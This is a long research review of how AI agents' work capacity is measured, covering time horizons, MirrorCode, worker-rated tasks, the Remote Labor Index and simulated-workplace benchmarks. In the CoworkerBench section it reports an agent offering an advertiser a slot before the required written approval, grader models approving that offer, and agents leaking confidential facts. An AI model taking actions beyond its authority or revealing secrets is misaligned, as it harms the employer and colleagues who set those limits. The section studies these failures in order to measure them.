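The largest effect came from a hypothetical error in the same direction on every task. If METR's testers were all faster or all slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a horizon measured at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

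Doubling times, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes c times as long as METR thought, the horizons h₁ and h₂ of an older and a newer model both grow by the factor c, which cancels when we compare them:

(c × h₂) / (c × h₁) = h₂ / h₁

A constant error therefore shifts forecasts only modestly. An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would move the date when agents reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

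An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and AI has progressed faster than the chart suggests. If experts overestimate the length of tasks that nobody has finished, the error is in the opposite direction, and the chart overstates AI's progress. This kind of error becomes more of a concern as the collection relies more on estimates.

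### Very long tasks that a program can check

Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode, a benchmark with tasks that can be almost any length and results that a program can still check. An agent has to rebuild an existing program that people operate by typing commands. It gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, but not the source code. When the documentation is unclear, it can run the copy on some input and see the output. The rebuilt program has to behave exactly like the original.

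The builders can make the test harder by choosing a bigger program. The smallest are simple utilities, such as one that extracts the folder name from a file path. The largest so far, including Apple's programming language Pkl, have around 100,000 lines of code. Adamczewski, who led the work, thinks the same setup could work for programs with tens of millions of lines, such as the core of the Linux operating system.

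Adamczewski expected MirrorCode to be very hard for AI, but agents saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. In the experiments he described on the podcast, the best agents could rebuild almost everything except the largest programs. The largest program they had definitely completed turns Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, into web pages. The original has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it, though he calls this "extremely speculative" and has no human data. The agents had not finished the largest programs after processing up to about a billion tokens, but he guessed they would with a bigger budget.

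Cotra saw the same pattern elsewhere in March. The best agent then had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but she thought agents could already do more than 100 hours' worth of work if the instructions were extremely precise. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code so a computer can run it), and had moved a large game to a new system. The results had flaws, but each project would have taken a person weeks or months.

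Precise instructions help because an agent can always check how much is left to do. According to Adamczewski, agents on MirrorCode keep working long after their history becomes too long to keep in full, by summarizing their earlier work. They can also compare their version with a working copy of the original program, which gives them an error signal they often lack in office software. If their version prints a different date, they know there is a mistake to fix.

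MirrorCode therefore selects for projects in which somebody has already made all the decisions. The original developers of Pkl had to work out what programmers wanted from a new language, which features to leave out and when it was good enough to release. An agent that rebuilds Pkl can look up the results of these choices. Some companies do pay for this kind of work, for example to replace an old payroll system with one that must produce the same payslips. But most clients who commission software don't have a finished version to copy. A very high score on MirrorCode would be strong evidence that agents can carry out long projects, but weak evidence that they can run one from the start.

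### What a fixed set of tasks leaves out

Goals that change during a project are hard to put into a benchmark because every model has to get the same test. Suppose a charity asks an agent to build a donor database over six months. In the second month, the director tries a first version, realizes that the staff mostly need help with thank-you letters, and changes the plan. A different first version might have led to a different change, or to none. Two agents that started with the same assignment could then be working on different ones, and it would be hard to tell from their results which agent is better. Benchmark builders could script a change of plan for week six, but that change would not depend on what the agent had delivered.

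Feedback also takes much longer than in a benchmark. In MirrorCode, an agent can check a guess within seconds. The charity may have to wait until December, when many people make their donations, to find out whether the new letters work. Even then, either the letters or a news story about the charity could explain a good December, and the director and the treasurer may disagree about whether the project succeeded. Lee notes that people struggle to judge human workers in such cases too.

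Some mistakes only show up after the project has ended, so a benchmark that grades the work on delivery would miss them. If an agent building a donor database records each married couple as a single donor, the database will pass every check on delivery. But if a couple separates a year later, somebody will have to work out which of them made which gifts.

Human completion time is a less meaningful measure for projects that take months. METR's figures are for people new to a project, who work far more slowly than people who know it well, but nobody is still new after three months. How long a six-month project takes therefore depends heavily on how quickly the person doing it learns.

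Simulations like Bansal and colleagues' wholesale company can fit months of work into a few hours. But the designers must decide in advance how customers react, so a simulation only penalizes mistakes they anticipated. A company could instead give an agent a real job for six months. The company would learn a lot about that job, but it would have only one result and nothing to compare it with. At the current rate of progress, the best agents' time horizon would also roughly triple in those six months, so the result would describe a model the company had probably already replaced.

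## Does AI success fall as tasks get longer?

We can't yet compare agents on many month-long projects, but we can test the length explanation on shorter tasks. If length is what stops AI, success should fall steadily as tasks grow from ten minutes to a week, in sales and design as well as in software. Researchers have tested this on thousands of tasks outside software and often found little or no decline.

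Theories differ on how much success should fall. If errors simply compound, an agent that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks will succeed on 0.6% of ten-hour tasks (0.6^10). METR's formula predicts a gentler decline. It assumes that making a task ten times as long always lowers the logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount. This amount is the slope of the curve, and a slope of zero would mean that length makes no difference.

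METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that on METR's own tasks, which are mostly software, the log-odds of success fall by an average of about 0.6 each time task length doubles. At that rate, making a task ten times longer (3.3 doublings) would lower the log-odds by about 2.0, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 17%.

### Length and difficulty in METR's data

AI success can fall steeply with task length on average, yet hardly change with length over some ranges. Nguyen and Fithian found one such range in METR's data, among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks largely from which of 26 AI models solved it, much as exam designers do with questions. They then fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, to see how a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans.

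Outside that stretch, difficulty rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so METR's assumption of a constant slope holds fairly well overall. But a model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length. The flexible curve also did better than the straight line at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, by all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian used.

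As with GPT-5, success in METR's repeated runs depended heavily on the particular task, not only on how long it takes a human. If a model's chance of success depended only on that length, the model would get the same result on every run of a task about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happened 83% of the time.

METR's horizons may still be a good guide to which models are more capable. After rescaling, they almost exactly match a general ability score that Nguyen and Fithian calculated without converting it into time. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line stays straight for tasks longer than today's. It could flatten again or steepen.

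### Tasks from five minutes to a week

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested the length explanation on a much wider range of work. The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, used GPT-4 to select O\*NET tasks where a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to turn them into short, realistic assignments that contained all the necessary information. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each assignment in at most 700 words.

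In one five-minute assignment, a restaurant server whose payment system has just failed has to write three checks for a party of five, with half-price appetizers and different tax rates for food and alcohol. One model put a $6 charge for a shared plate of calamari on each of two checks, though the plate cost $6 in total. In a week-long assignment, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with two sites, three shifts, a union and a budget of $150,000.

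The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't know that AI had written the responses. They scored each response from 1 to 9, as a manager would see it. A 1 means starting from scratch, and scores from 4 to 6 mean the response is useful after editing. A 7 means it meets the minimum requirements without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's work, and a 9 means it is better. The main analysis counts 7 or higher as a success. Raters also estimated how long each assignment would take a person. Half of the estimates were 2.75 hours or less, and about a tenth were over 25 hours.

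In the July 2026 version of the study by Mertens and colleagues, which has 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks, 60% of the responses succeeded. Making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate only to about 53%, a drop of 0.27 in log-odds. The first version, from March, had more than 17,000 ratings on just over 3,000 tasks and found a similar drop of 0.31, which takes 60% to 52%.

| | Fall in log-odds when a task is ten times as long | A 60% success rate becomes |
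|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks in a row, all of which must succeed | 5.5 | 0.6% |
| METR's tasks, METR's average slope | 2.0 | 17% |
| METR's tasks, as refitted by Mertens and colleagues | 1.08 | 34% |
| Worker ratings, July 2026 | 0.27 | 53% |

The two slopes for METR's tasks differ, perhaps because Mertens and colleagues fitted a single curve to models of very different ability, which would flatten the curve. Even their slope, the lower of the two, is four times the slope in the worker ratings. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks reduced the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99.

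The study's title refers to two ways workers could experience AI progress. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length within a short time, like a wave that suddenly reaches workers. If success falls only slightly with length, it rises gradually on tasks of every length as AI improves, like a tide. Newer models in the study did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

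A flat curve also makes time horizons misleading. METR considers a horizon meaningless if most models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling, and the slope in the worker ratings is about 0.08. Mertens and colleagues nevertheless calculate that the length of task at which the best models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. For these models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year and the slope was 0.31 per tenfold increase in length. Dividing one by the other gives the yearly growth in task length, in powers of ten:

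0.41 / 0.31 ≈ 1.3, and 10^1.3 ≈ 20

Task length would therefore grow about twentyfold in a year, whereas with METR's slope of 2.0 the same improvement would make it grow by only 60%. Mertens and colleagues recognize the problem and prefer to report the rise in success rates, about eight to ten percentage points a year.

### Differences between occupations

The slope varied between job families, though in no family was it close to METR's:

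| Job family | Success rate | Slope per tenfold increase | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 | 1,770 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | −0.34 | 2,725 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 | 5,755 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 | 6,510 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 | 5,680 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 | 5,235 |
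| Legal | 49.8% | +0.07 | 600 |

AI success clearly fell as tasks got longer in half of the 22 job families. In the others, the slope was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With over 5,000 ratings, the curve for healthcare practitioners does seem nearly flat, but law has so few ratings that its true slope could be as steep as management's. These estimates also need a lot of data to settle, since the steepest slope went from 0.93 in the first version to 0.39 in July.

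If METR's curve were steep because software is unusual, the slope for computer and mathematical jobs should be steeper than average, but it is close to the average for all jobs. The form of the tasks probably matters more than the field. METR's agents have to produce something that works, such as a program that passes its tests, while the models in the survey wrote short texts that people judged acceptable or not.

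Mertens and colleagues offer a model of what the slope could mean. A task that takes a person T hours contains N steps that depend on one another, and a fatal error in any of them ruins the result:

N = N₀ × T^γ

A task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps if γ is 1, and hardly any more if γ is close to 0. The number of dependent steps an AI model can complete before its first fatal error varies from one attempt to the next. If σ measures how widely this number varies on a logarithmic scale, the log-odds of success fall by γ/σ for every tenfold increase in task length.

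If the number of dependent steps grows in proportion to time in METR's tasks (γ = 1), and σ is the same in both sets of data, the slopes of 1.08 and 0.27 imply that γ is 0.25 for the survey tasks. A survey task that takes ten times as long would then have only about 1.8 times as many dependent steps (10^0.25).

But the assumption about σ may well be wrong. An AI that fails some tasks at the first step and could continue almost indefinitely on others has a large σ, which alone would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues present their mathematical model as one possible interpretation, and the slopes they measured don't depend on it.

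### Length on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because an agent has to deliver the finished files a client ordered. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken to complete them, and found that each model's pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The center declined to calculate a time horizon because the method assumes that work that takes people longer is harder for AI.

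Its examples include transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which are quick jobs for a skilled professional but which current models can't do. They also include some digital art and coding that would take a person hours but takes the models minutes.

Defenders of the length view can reply that the pass rates are too low to reveal a slope, since even the best of these models, Fable 5, passed only 38 of the 240 projects. It is possible to estimate how much of a slope so few successes could hide. The freelancers' times follow a log-normal distribution. Given their median and average, a typical project in the longer half takes about nine times as long as one in the shorter half. Fable 5's 38 passes should then divide roughly as follows:

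| If the slope per tenfold increase were | Passes in the shorter half | Passes in the longer half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27, as in the worker ratings | 21 | 17 |
| 1.08, as in the refit of METR's data | 27 | 11 |
| 2.0, METR's own average | 32 | 6 |

If the expected split were 21 and 17, chance could easily produce a flat or slightly rising line, so the index can't rule out that length has a mild effect. Chance would rarely produce such a line if the expected split were 27 and 11, and hardly ever if it were 32 and 6. Freelance projects therefore probably don't follow the curve METR found for software.

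The short projects are even stronger evidence against the view that task length explains AI failures. Half of the index's projects took people 11.5 hours or less. A model whose time horizon on freelance work matched the 16 hours or more that METR estimated in May would have passed most of them. Since Fable 5's pass rate didn't fall with length, it can have passed at most about one in six of these short projects, and something other than length must have caused the other failures.

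Success might fall with length within each category of project but look flat overall if long projects happen to be in categories that suit AI, such as coding. The index has too few successes to check this for its 23 categories. Mertens and colleagues could check it in the worker ratings. When they compared tasks within the same occupation, the slope was even flatter, at 0.17, so mixing occupations had exaggerated the effect of length in that study.

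### Computer work where longer tasks are harder

Outside programming, the best evidence that AI success falls as tasks get longer comes from *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of 108 tasks in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs and copies of websites. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer.

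Strict grading may partly explain why agents complete fewer of the longer tasks. An agent must pass every check to complete a task. Tasks have 27 checks on average, and longer tasks probably have more. But longer tasks were also harder when agents got partial credit. The agents' average score was below 0.3 on 76% of the tasks that take people over two hours, and on 44% of those that take under half an hour.

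In many of the long tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, collecting receipts from an inbox, matching them with bank charges and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what belongs in the claim. Agents often lost exact amounts or missed attachments. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

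On the same benchmark, short tasks can still be hard for agents when they require something agents are bad at. Only 11% of the tasks that take people under half an hour were easy for agents. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the screen. A person closes it easily, but by the time an agent has studied a screenshot and clicked, the button has moved. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends from software tasks "transfer only partially" to general computer use.

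Data from actual use fall somewhere in between. Anthropic compared Claude's success rate on tasks with the time a person would need to do them. The Decoder reports that Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks under an hour and about 45% of tasks over five hours, among requests that customers' software sent in November 2025. The log-odds of success fell by 0.6 over at least a fivefold difference in length, so the slope is at most 0.9 per tenfold increase in length. Claude itself estimated both the human times and whether it had succeeded. Customers also choose what to send, and if they avoid long tasks they expect Claude to fail, the true slope is steeper.

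### What the worker survey leaves out

A serious limitation of the survey's flat curve is that its long assignments weren't long for the AI. A training specialist who spends a week on a leadership program would interview supervisors, negotiate selection criteria with the union and write the course materials. The model got the relevant facts in a prompt of about 150 words and replied with a description of the program. The week the rater had in mind probably included work that the model never had to do, and that is the work in which an early mistake could have spread.

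Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they had to leave out work that involves opening and editing files or repeated exchanges with other people. They argue that the 700-word limit should, if anything, have hurt the models on long tasks and made the curve steeper, and that most responses were well below the limit. The limit would have hurt the models if raters expected a complete product, but it would have made long tasks easier if raters accepted an outline as a fair answer to a short prompt.

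The slope was even flatter, at 0.21, when responses needed a 9 to pass, the score for work better than an average employee's. Only 27% of responses met that standard. This result gives little support to the objection that "minimally sufficient" is a low standard that might let weak answers to long assignments pass. But whatever the passing score is, a rater can't learn from 700 words whether the leadership program would work.

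Errors in the raters' time estimates would also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a true slope of 1.08 into 0.27. Errors that large are unlikely for familiar work, though smaller ones may make the measured slope shallower than the true one.

The survey is good evidence that models can answer a request for a week's work almost as acceptably as a request for an hour's work, but weak evidence that an agent could carry out the week's work. The Remote Labor Index tests this more directly, since its agents had to produce the animation or the floor plan itself, and their success rate didn't fall as tasks got longer either.

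### Labor time and dependent steps

METR defines a time horizon as an amount of "serial human labor", which means work where each step needs the result of the one before. A job can take many hours without much of it being serial. For example, a designer who spends 40 hours drawing 40 icons can replace a bad one in an hour, and the other 39 are unaffected. But if a programmer spends 40 hours tracing a fault in a payroll system, a wrong conclusion on Monday may waste the rest of the week.

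Most of the designer's time also goes into drawing, which an image generator does in seconds. A project that takes a person 40 hours may therefore take an AI very few steps. This would explain why long creative projects on the index are no harder for agents than short ones.

Independent parts can still cause failures. If an agent gets each of 40 icons right 98% of the time and the client rejects the whole set for one bad icon, the set passes only 45% of the time (0.98^40). The agent can easily fix this by checking the icons and redoing the bad ones, but only if it can recognize them. That depends on how well it judges design and has little to do with the length of the project.

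METR found the same distinction in benchmarks where a model answers questions about a video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop given the difference in length. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more basic steps, since a question usually concerns only a few moments of the video. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the small drop, METR tested GPT-4o mini on a benchmark that marks the relevant clips. The length of those clips also made little or no difference to the model's success rate.

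Price is another poor guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with what the client paid. This surprised METR, because the work resembles its own software tasks and higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original study, wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know why.

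A steep drop in success as tasks get longer doesn't prove that length is the cause, either. The drop was even steeper on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on METR's tasks. METR suspects that the problems that take people longer are also harder in other ways, such as by needing a cleverer idea. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits METR's curve to a well-known collection of math-based programming puzzles, likewise treats the resulting time horizons as "benchmark-specific" summaries that don't show why success falls.

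Human time is therefore a reasonable measure of difficulty only where longer work contains more steps that depend on one another, as debugging and expense claims often do. It is a poor measure where the hours come from volume or manual effort, or where a short task needs good hearing or fast reactions. A software horizon of 40 hours doesn't imply that an agent can do a week-long design project, or even a two-hour music transcription. A better test of whether success falls with length would compare projects that take people the same number of hours but differ in how many decisions rest on earlier ones, but none of these studies counted such decisions.

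## The view that the hard part of a job is the people around it

An account manager can calculate a hospital's discount in seconds. But before offering it, they have to know that a sales director must approve it, get that approval before the hospital's deadline, and avoid saying anything in the meantime that sounds like a promise. On this view, AI can pass tests of separate tasks and still be unable to do most jobs, because much of a job's difficulty comes from what other people know, expect and have the right to decide. Benchmarks leave out that difficulty when they put everything a task requires into one prompt.

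### Why a job is more than its tasks

The economist Luis Garicano made this argument in April 2026 in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. He was replying to Dario Amodei's forecast that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Garicano assumes that Amodei is right about the technology but thinks many of the jobs would survive, because firms buy bundles of tasks, and AI can take over one task only if a firm can cheaply separate it from the others.

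Travel agents had a weak bundle of tasks, because customers no longer needed an agent to book flights once they could do it online. Travel agent employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The remaining agents moved into planning expensive trips, and average earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Accountants have a stronger bundle. A 2013 study estimated a 94% probability that computers would automate their work, but the United States still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official projections show 5% growth by 2034. The same projections show a 6% fall for bookkeeping clerks, who mostly record transactions. An accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and is legally liable for it.

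The tasks bundled into a job are hard to separate if nobody knows in advance which ones a customer will need. One Chinese customer service firm had used its own AI model for two years and still needed people, because a routine call can turn delicate halfway through and constantly switching between AI and staff would cost too much. Doing one task can also help a worker do another better, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient.

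Managers also settle questions that no contract covers. A construction contract may set a delivery date without specifying who goes first when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone has to decide, and whoever loses has to accept the decision. Garicano argues that people accept such decisions partly because they can sue, fire or blame the manager if things go badly. No comparable arrangements exist for AI.

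This argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI lacks the skill to work within other people's authority and keep their secrets, which a benchmark can test. The second is that AI lacks the legal and social standing to make certain decisions, however skilled it is. If standing is the obstacle, it is part of the adoption gap, and higher benchmark scores won't remove it.

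Garicano's argument is also little help in predicting how many people will keep their jobs. The travel agent's job survived, but most of the positions didn't. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports Garicano's own warning that an unpredictable, social job, such as a receptionist's, isn't automatically safe. Tasks stay together in one job partly because of coordination costs. Coordinating with an AI costs almost nothing, so firms may be able to split up jobs that used to be too expensive to divide.

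### What 522 benchmarks cover

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organizational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker already has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty arises when the worker has to find these, reconcile them or get them from other people.

Their example is a human resources employee who has to determine employees' official service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other or be confidential. Most benchmarks instead resemble a complex engineering problem with a complete specification, where the solution is difficult but all the necessary information is provided.

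Barres and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six organizational features: activities that depend on one another, scattered information, authority, timing, conflicting interests and conditions that change during the work. Only 118 (23%) claim to include any of them. Authority usually takes the form of a written policy, scattered information usually means documents the AI has to reconcile, and work with colleagues is nearly absent.

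*MiniCorp* (2026) describes most workplace benchmarks as shortening the work "until a company becomes a task". There are practical reasons for leaving colleagues out. When colleagues react to an agent, it is hard to give every model the same test, just as it is when goals change. Language models can play the colleagues, but nobody knows yet how well they stand in for real ones.

### A workday among simulated colleagues

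The survey doesn't show whether AI is bad at the part of a job that benchmarks leave out. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Mercor built to test this. An agent takes over one employee's position for a day, starting with a name, a job title and a folder of material such as the company handbook. Its work comes from requests rather than an assigned task. Some requests are already in its inbox, and others arrive by email, chat or calendar.

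The 100 workdays cover 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing and logistics. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plays the 482 coworkers, who have their own roles, authority and goals. They can pressure the agent, withhold information or refuse a request. They act only when scripted to, or when the agent contacts them or changes something that reaches them. The simulated clock moves only when the agent acts, so slow responses don't cause missed deadlines. The researchers discard any run in which a scripted event didn't happen as written.

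The benchmark has 566 checks, each for one thing the agent must do or, in about 29% of cases, must not do. The agent passes a workday only if it passes every check. Another copy of DeepSeek grades the work.

In one task, the agent is the programming director of a TV station, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. The agent has to rebuild the schedule, update the listings and keep the control room and newsroom informed. Under the advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, the agent must not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing.

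OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, attempted this workday three times and passed every check in one attempt. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it. The email was easy to write, and the agent did most of the other work correctly, but it didn't have the authority to offer the slot on its own.

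This was probably more than a slip. Five AI models each read the two failed workdays three times without seeing the checks, and in all 30 readings they concluded that the agent had handled the day well. In 19 of them, the model described the offer and approved of it. Fable 5.2 wrote that "the slot is hers to schedule".

The same pattern appears across the benchmark:

| What the check tests | Checks | Average pass rate, eleven models | Three strongest configurations |
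|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 238 | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organizational work other than discretion and fairness | 254 | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness | 74 | 61.3% | 74.1% |

The average for all organizational checks is 69.7%. The strongest configurations, each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort, have closed much of the gap on ordinary organizational work, such as telling the right person about a problem in time, but still fail about a quarter of the checks on discretion and fairness.

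The most common failure on the discretion and fairness checks is to reveal a secret while refusing to share it. For example, an agent might tell a colleague that it can't discuss Maria's promotion until Friday. Such leaks account for 20% of failures on these checks, and 29% among the strongest configurations.

More reasoning helps agents complete work much more than it helps them avoid forbidden actions. When Barres and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, failures to take a required action fell by 30%, but forbidden actions fell by only 10%. An agent with more time to think can find a forgotten request in its inbox. But if it wrongly believes it has the authority to offer the advertising slot, it may spend the extra time improving the offer.

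### Success at least once and success every time

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of single runs. It passed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% every time. Suppose instead that it had the same 68.2% chance on every task, and that each run was independent of the others. The results would then be:

At least one success: 1 − (1 − 0.682)³ ≈ 97%

Success every time: 0.682³ ≈ 32%

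| Result over three runs | With equal and independent odds | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 32% | 50% |
| Passed once or twice | 65% | 34% |
| Never passed | 3% | 16% |

The agent's failures cluster in certain tasks. In these results, when the agent passed a task in one run, it passed the same task in another run about five times in six, compared with only a little over a third of the time after a failed run. It handles some workdays dependably and almost never gets others right, so a company can learn something from a trial.

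After a successful trial, about one workday in six would still go wrong. The trial is also weaker evidence about other models, because they fail on different tasks. Across tasks, the pass rates of two models have an average correlation of only 0.37, after allowing for chance differences between runs.

If nobody checks the agent's work, the relevant figure is again the share of tasks it passes every time. A client choosing among three logo designs needs only one good one, so the share passed at least once is more relevant. The choice of figure can reverse a ranking. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed more of the tasks at least once than OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra (71% against 61%), but fewer every time (24% against 40%).

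### Whether general progress carries over

If organizational skill improves along with models' other abilities, this part of the measurement gap should close without special effort. Barres and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing 15 models' results with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. They separated the 36 checks on keeping confidences from the rest.

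The pass rate on the other checks had a correlation of 0.87 with the index, compared with 0.30 for keeping confidences. Squaring these correlations shows that the index accounts for about 76% of the variation between models on the other checks and 9% on keeping confidences. A company would therefore learn little from a model's general scores about whether the model will keep salary figures private.

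Models can improve even when the correlation is weak. The three weakest configurations failed 48.2% of the confidentiality checks, compared with 31.4% for the three strongest. On all other checks, the failure rate fell from 28.2% to 8.3%. Progress elsewhere seems to carry over to most organizational work, but less dependably to confidentiality.

Even this conclusion about secrets is tentative. With only 15 models, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.7. If we exclude the four models that Barres and colleagues used to select the tasks, along with two of their successors, the correlation rises to 0.43 for keeping secrets and falls to 0.75 for the other checks. With only nine models left, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

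The speed of recent progress is much clearer. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed 20.3% of single runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 68.2% in November. If the difficulty of working with people explains why AI still can't do many jobs, AI companies reduced that difficulty a lot in seven months.

### Professionals in the same seat

The researchers behind CoworkerBench chose situations that were technically easy but organizationally hard, so its scores don't estimate how often agents would fail in an ordinary office. AI coding agents produced 3,354 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 100. At least one of four test models had failed each of these at least once, and all four had failed 46 of them. The gap between 92.8% and 69.7% therefore partly reflects the design, and a benchmark with hard engineering problems and easygoing colleagues could reverse it.

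The simulated colleagues are another weakness. Real ones might be less patient, or might notice an agent about to make a mistake and stop it. To check how much the choice of model matters, Barres and colleagues had two other models play the coworkers on 30 tasks and found no significant change in three agents' scores. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a change of several points. All three models may also differ from people in the same ways.

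Like many benchmark builders, Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. Two of its staff also co-wrote the survey that found that benchmarks leave out organizational difficulty. The survey appeared in the same month as CoworkerBench. Mercor has released the code and all 100 tasks, so others can check whether the rules are reasonable. Independent reviewers found the situations realistic in 178 of 198 reviews.

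The most informative check came from 54 American professionals in business and financial operations, who took the agent's place. They had five to ten years' experience, and most had managed people. Working alone, they met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed only 6.2% of the workdays. An AI assistant raised the share of checks they met by about 20 percentage points. On 27 tasks, the researchers could compare them with agents check by check, combining workdays with and without the assistant:

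| What the check tests | Professionals | Average agent | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organizational work other than discretion and fairness | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The professionals did no better than the average agent on discretion and worse on everything else. These results make it hard to argue that agents fail at something ordinary workers do easily. But the conditions favored the agents. The professionals were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, so a whole workday took at most an hour. An agent could read every file without using extra simulated time.

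Time pressure explains unfinished work better than it explains a leaked secret, but unfamiliarity with the company may explain both. An employee of five years knows which customer is sensitive about delays and which manager wants to hear about a problem first. The professionals said they would, or probably would, have met 204 of the 286 missed checks in their own jobs. That may be optimistic, since they overestimated their own scores by 27 points on average. The best agents probably handle such a day better than a rushed newcomer would, but nobody has compared them with someone who knows the company.

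### Other simulated companies

TheAgentCompany, from 2024, was a forerunner of these benchmarks. Its agents worked in a simulated software company with internal websites, code repositories, chat and simulated coworkers. Barres and colleagues point out that these coworkers mostly served as sources of information. Agents rarely had to deal with conflicting interests.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies in which an agent works a nine-hour day with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. The agent must handle routine requests while moving a project along, and only colleagues can complete some parts of the project. New events arrive during the day. A program checks the results, and the agent fails the whole day if it takes a single prohibited action.

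Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these workdays and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. On CoworkerBench, Fable 5.2 passed 57.3% of single runs and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.3%. The two benchmarks differ in tasks and rules, so the similar scores may be partly coincidence. Still, both indicate that the best agents can often get through a day of mixed responsibilities, but can't yet do it dependably without supervision.

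*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out what it should be doing. Its simulated company has 120 tasks hidden in 44 employees' emails, chats, calendars and files, mixed in with requests that someone has already answered or that belong to a colleague. The agent lists the tasks it finds, then carries them out. Seventeen models scored between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1.

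Weaker models often failed to notice the work they were supposed to do. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 60 of the 120 tasks, which accounted for 65% of the credit it lost. Mid-range models found most tasks but often stopped before carrying them out. The strongest models lost most of their credit while doing the work, usually when operating business software.

### Giving agents what colleagues know

If agents fail because the information they need is scattered, they should succeed much more often when they are given it. Two experiments tried this, one by giving agents files and the other by giving them what colleagues know.

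Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events that happened there. In one condition, the agent could see everything an employee in its position could see, which was 775 files for some positions. In the other, as in many benchmarks, it got only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically about nine.

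Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the small folder and 68.0% with the full set of files. The whole difference arose because they found the necessary evidence less often in the full set. They read the necessary material for 90.4% of the criteria with the small folder and 72.8% with the full set. When they had read it, they met about the same share of the criteria in both conditions (82.7% and 84.2%).

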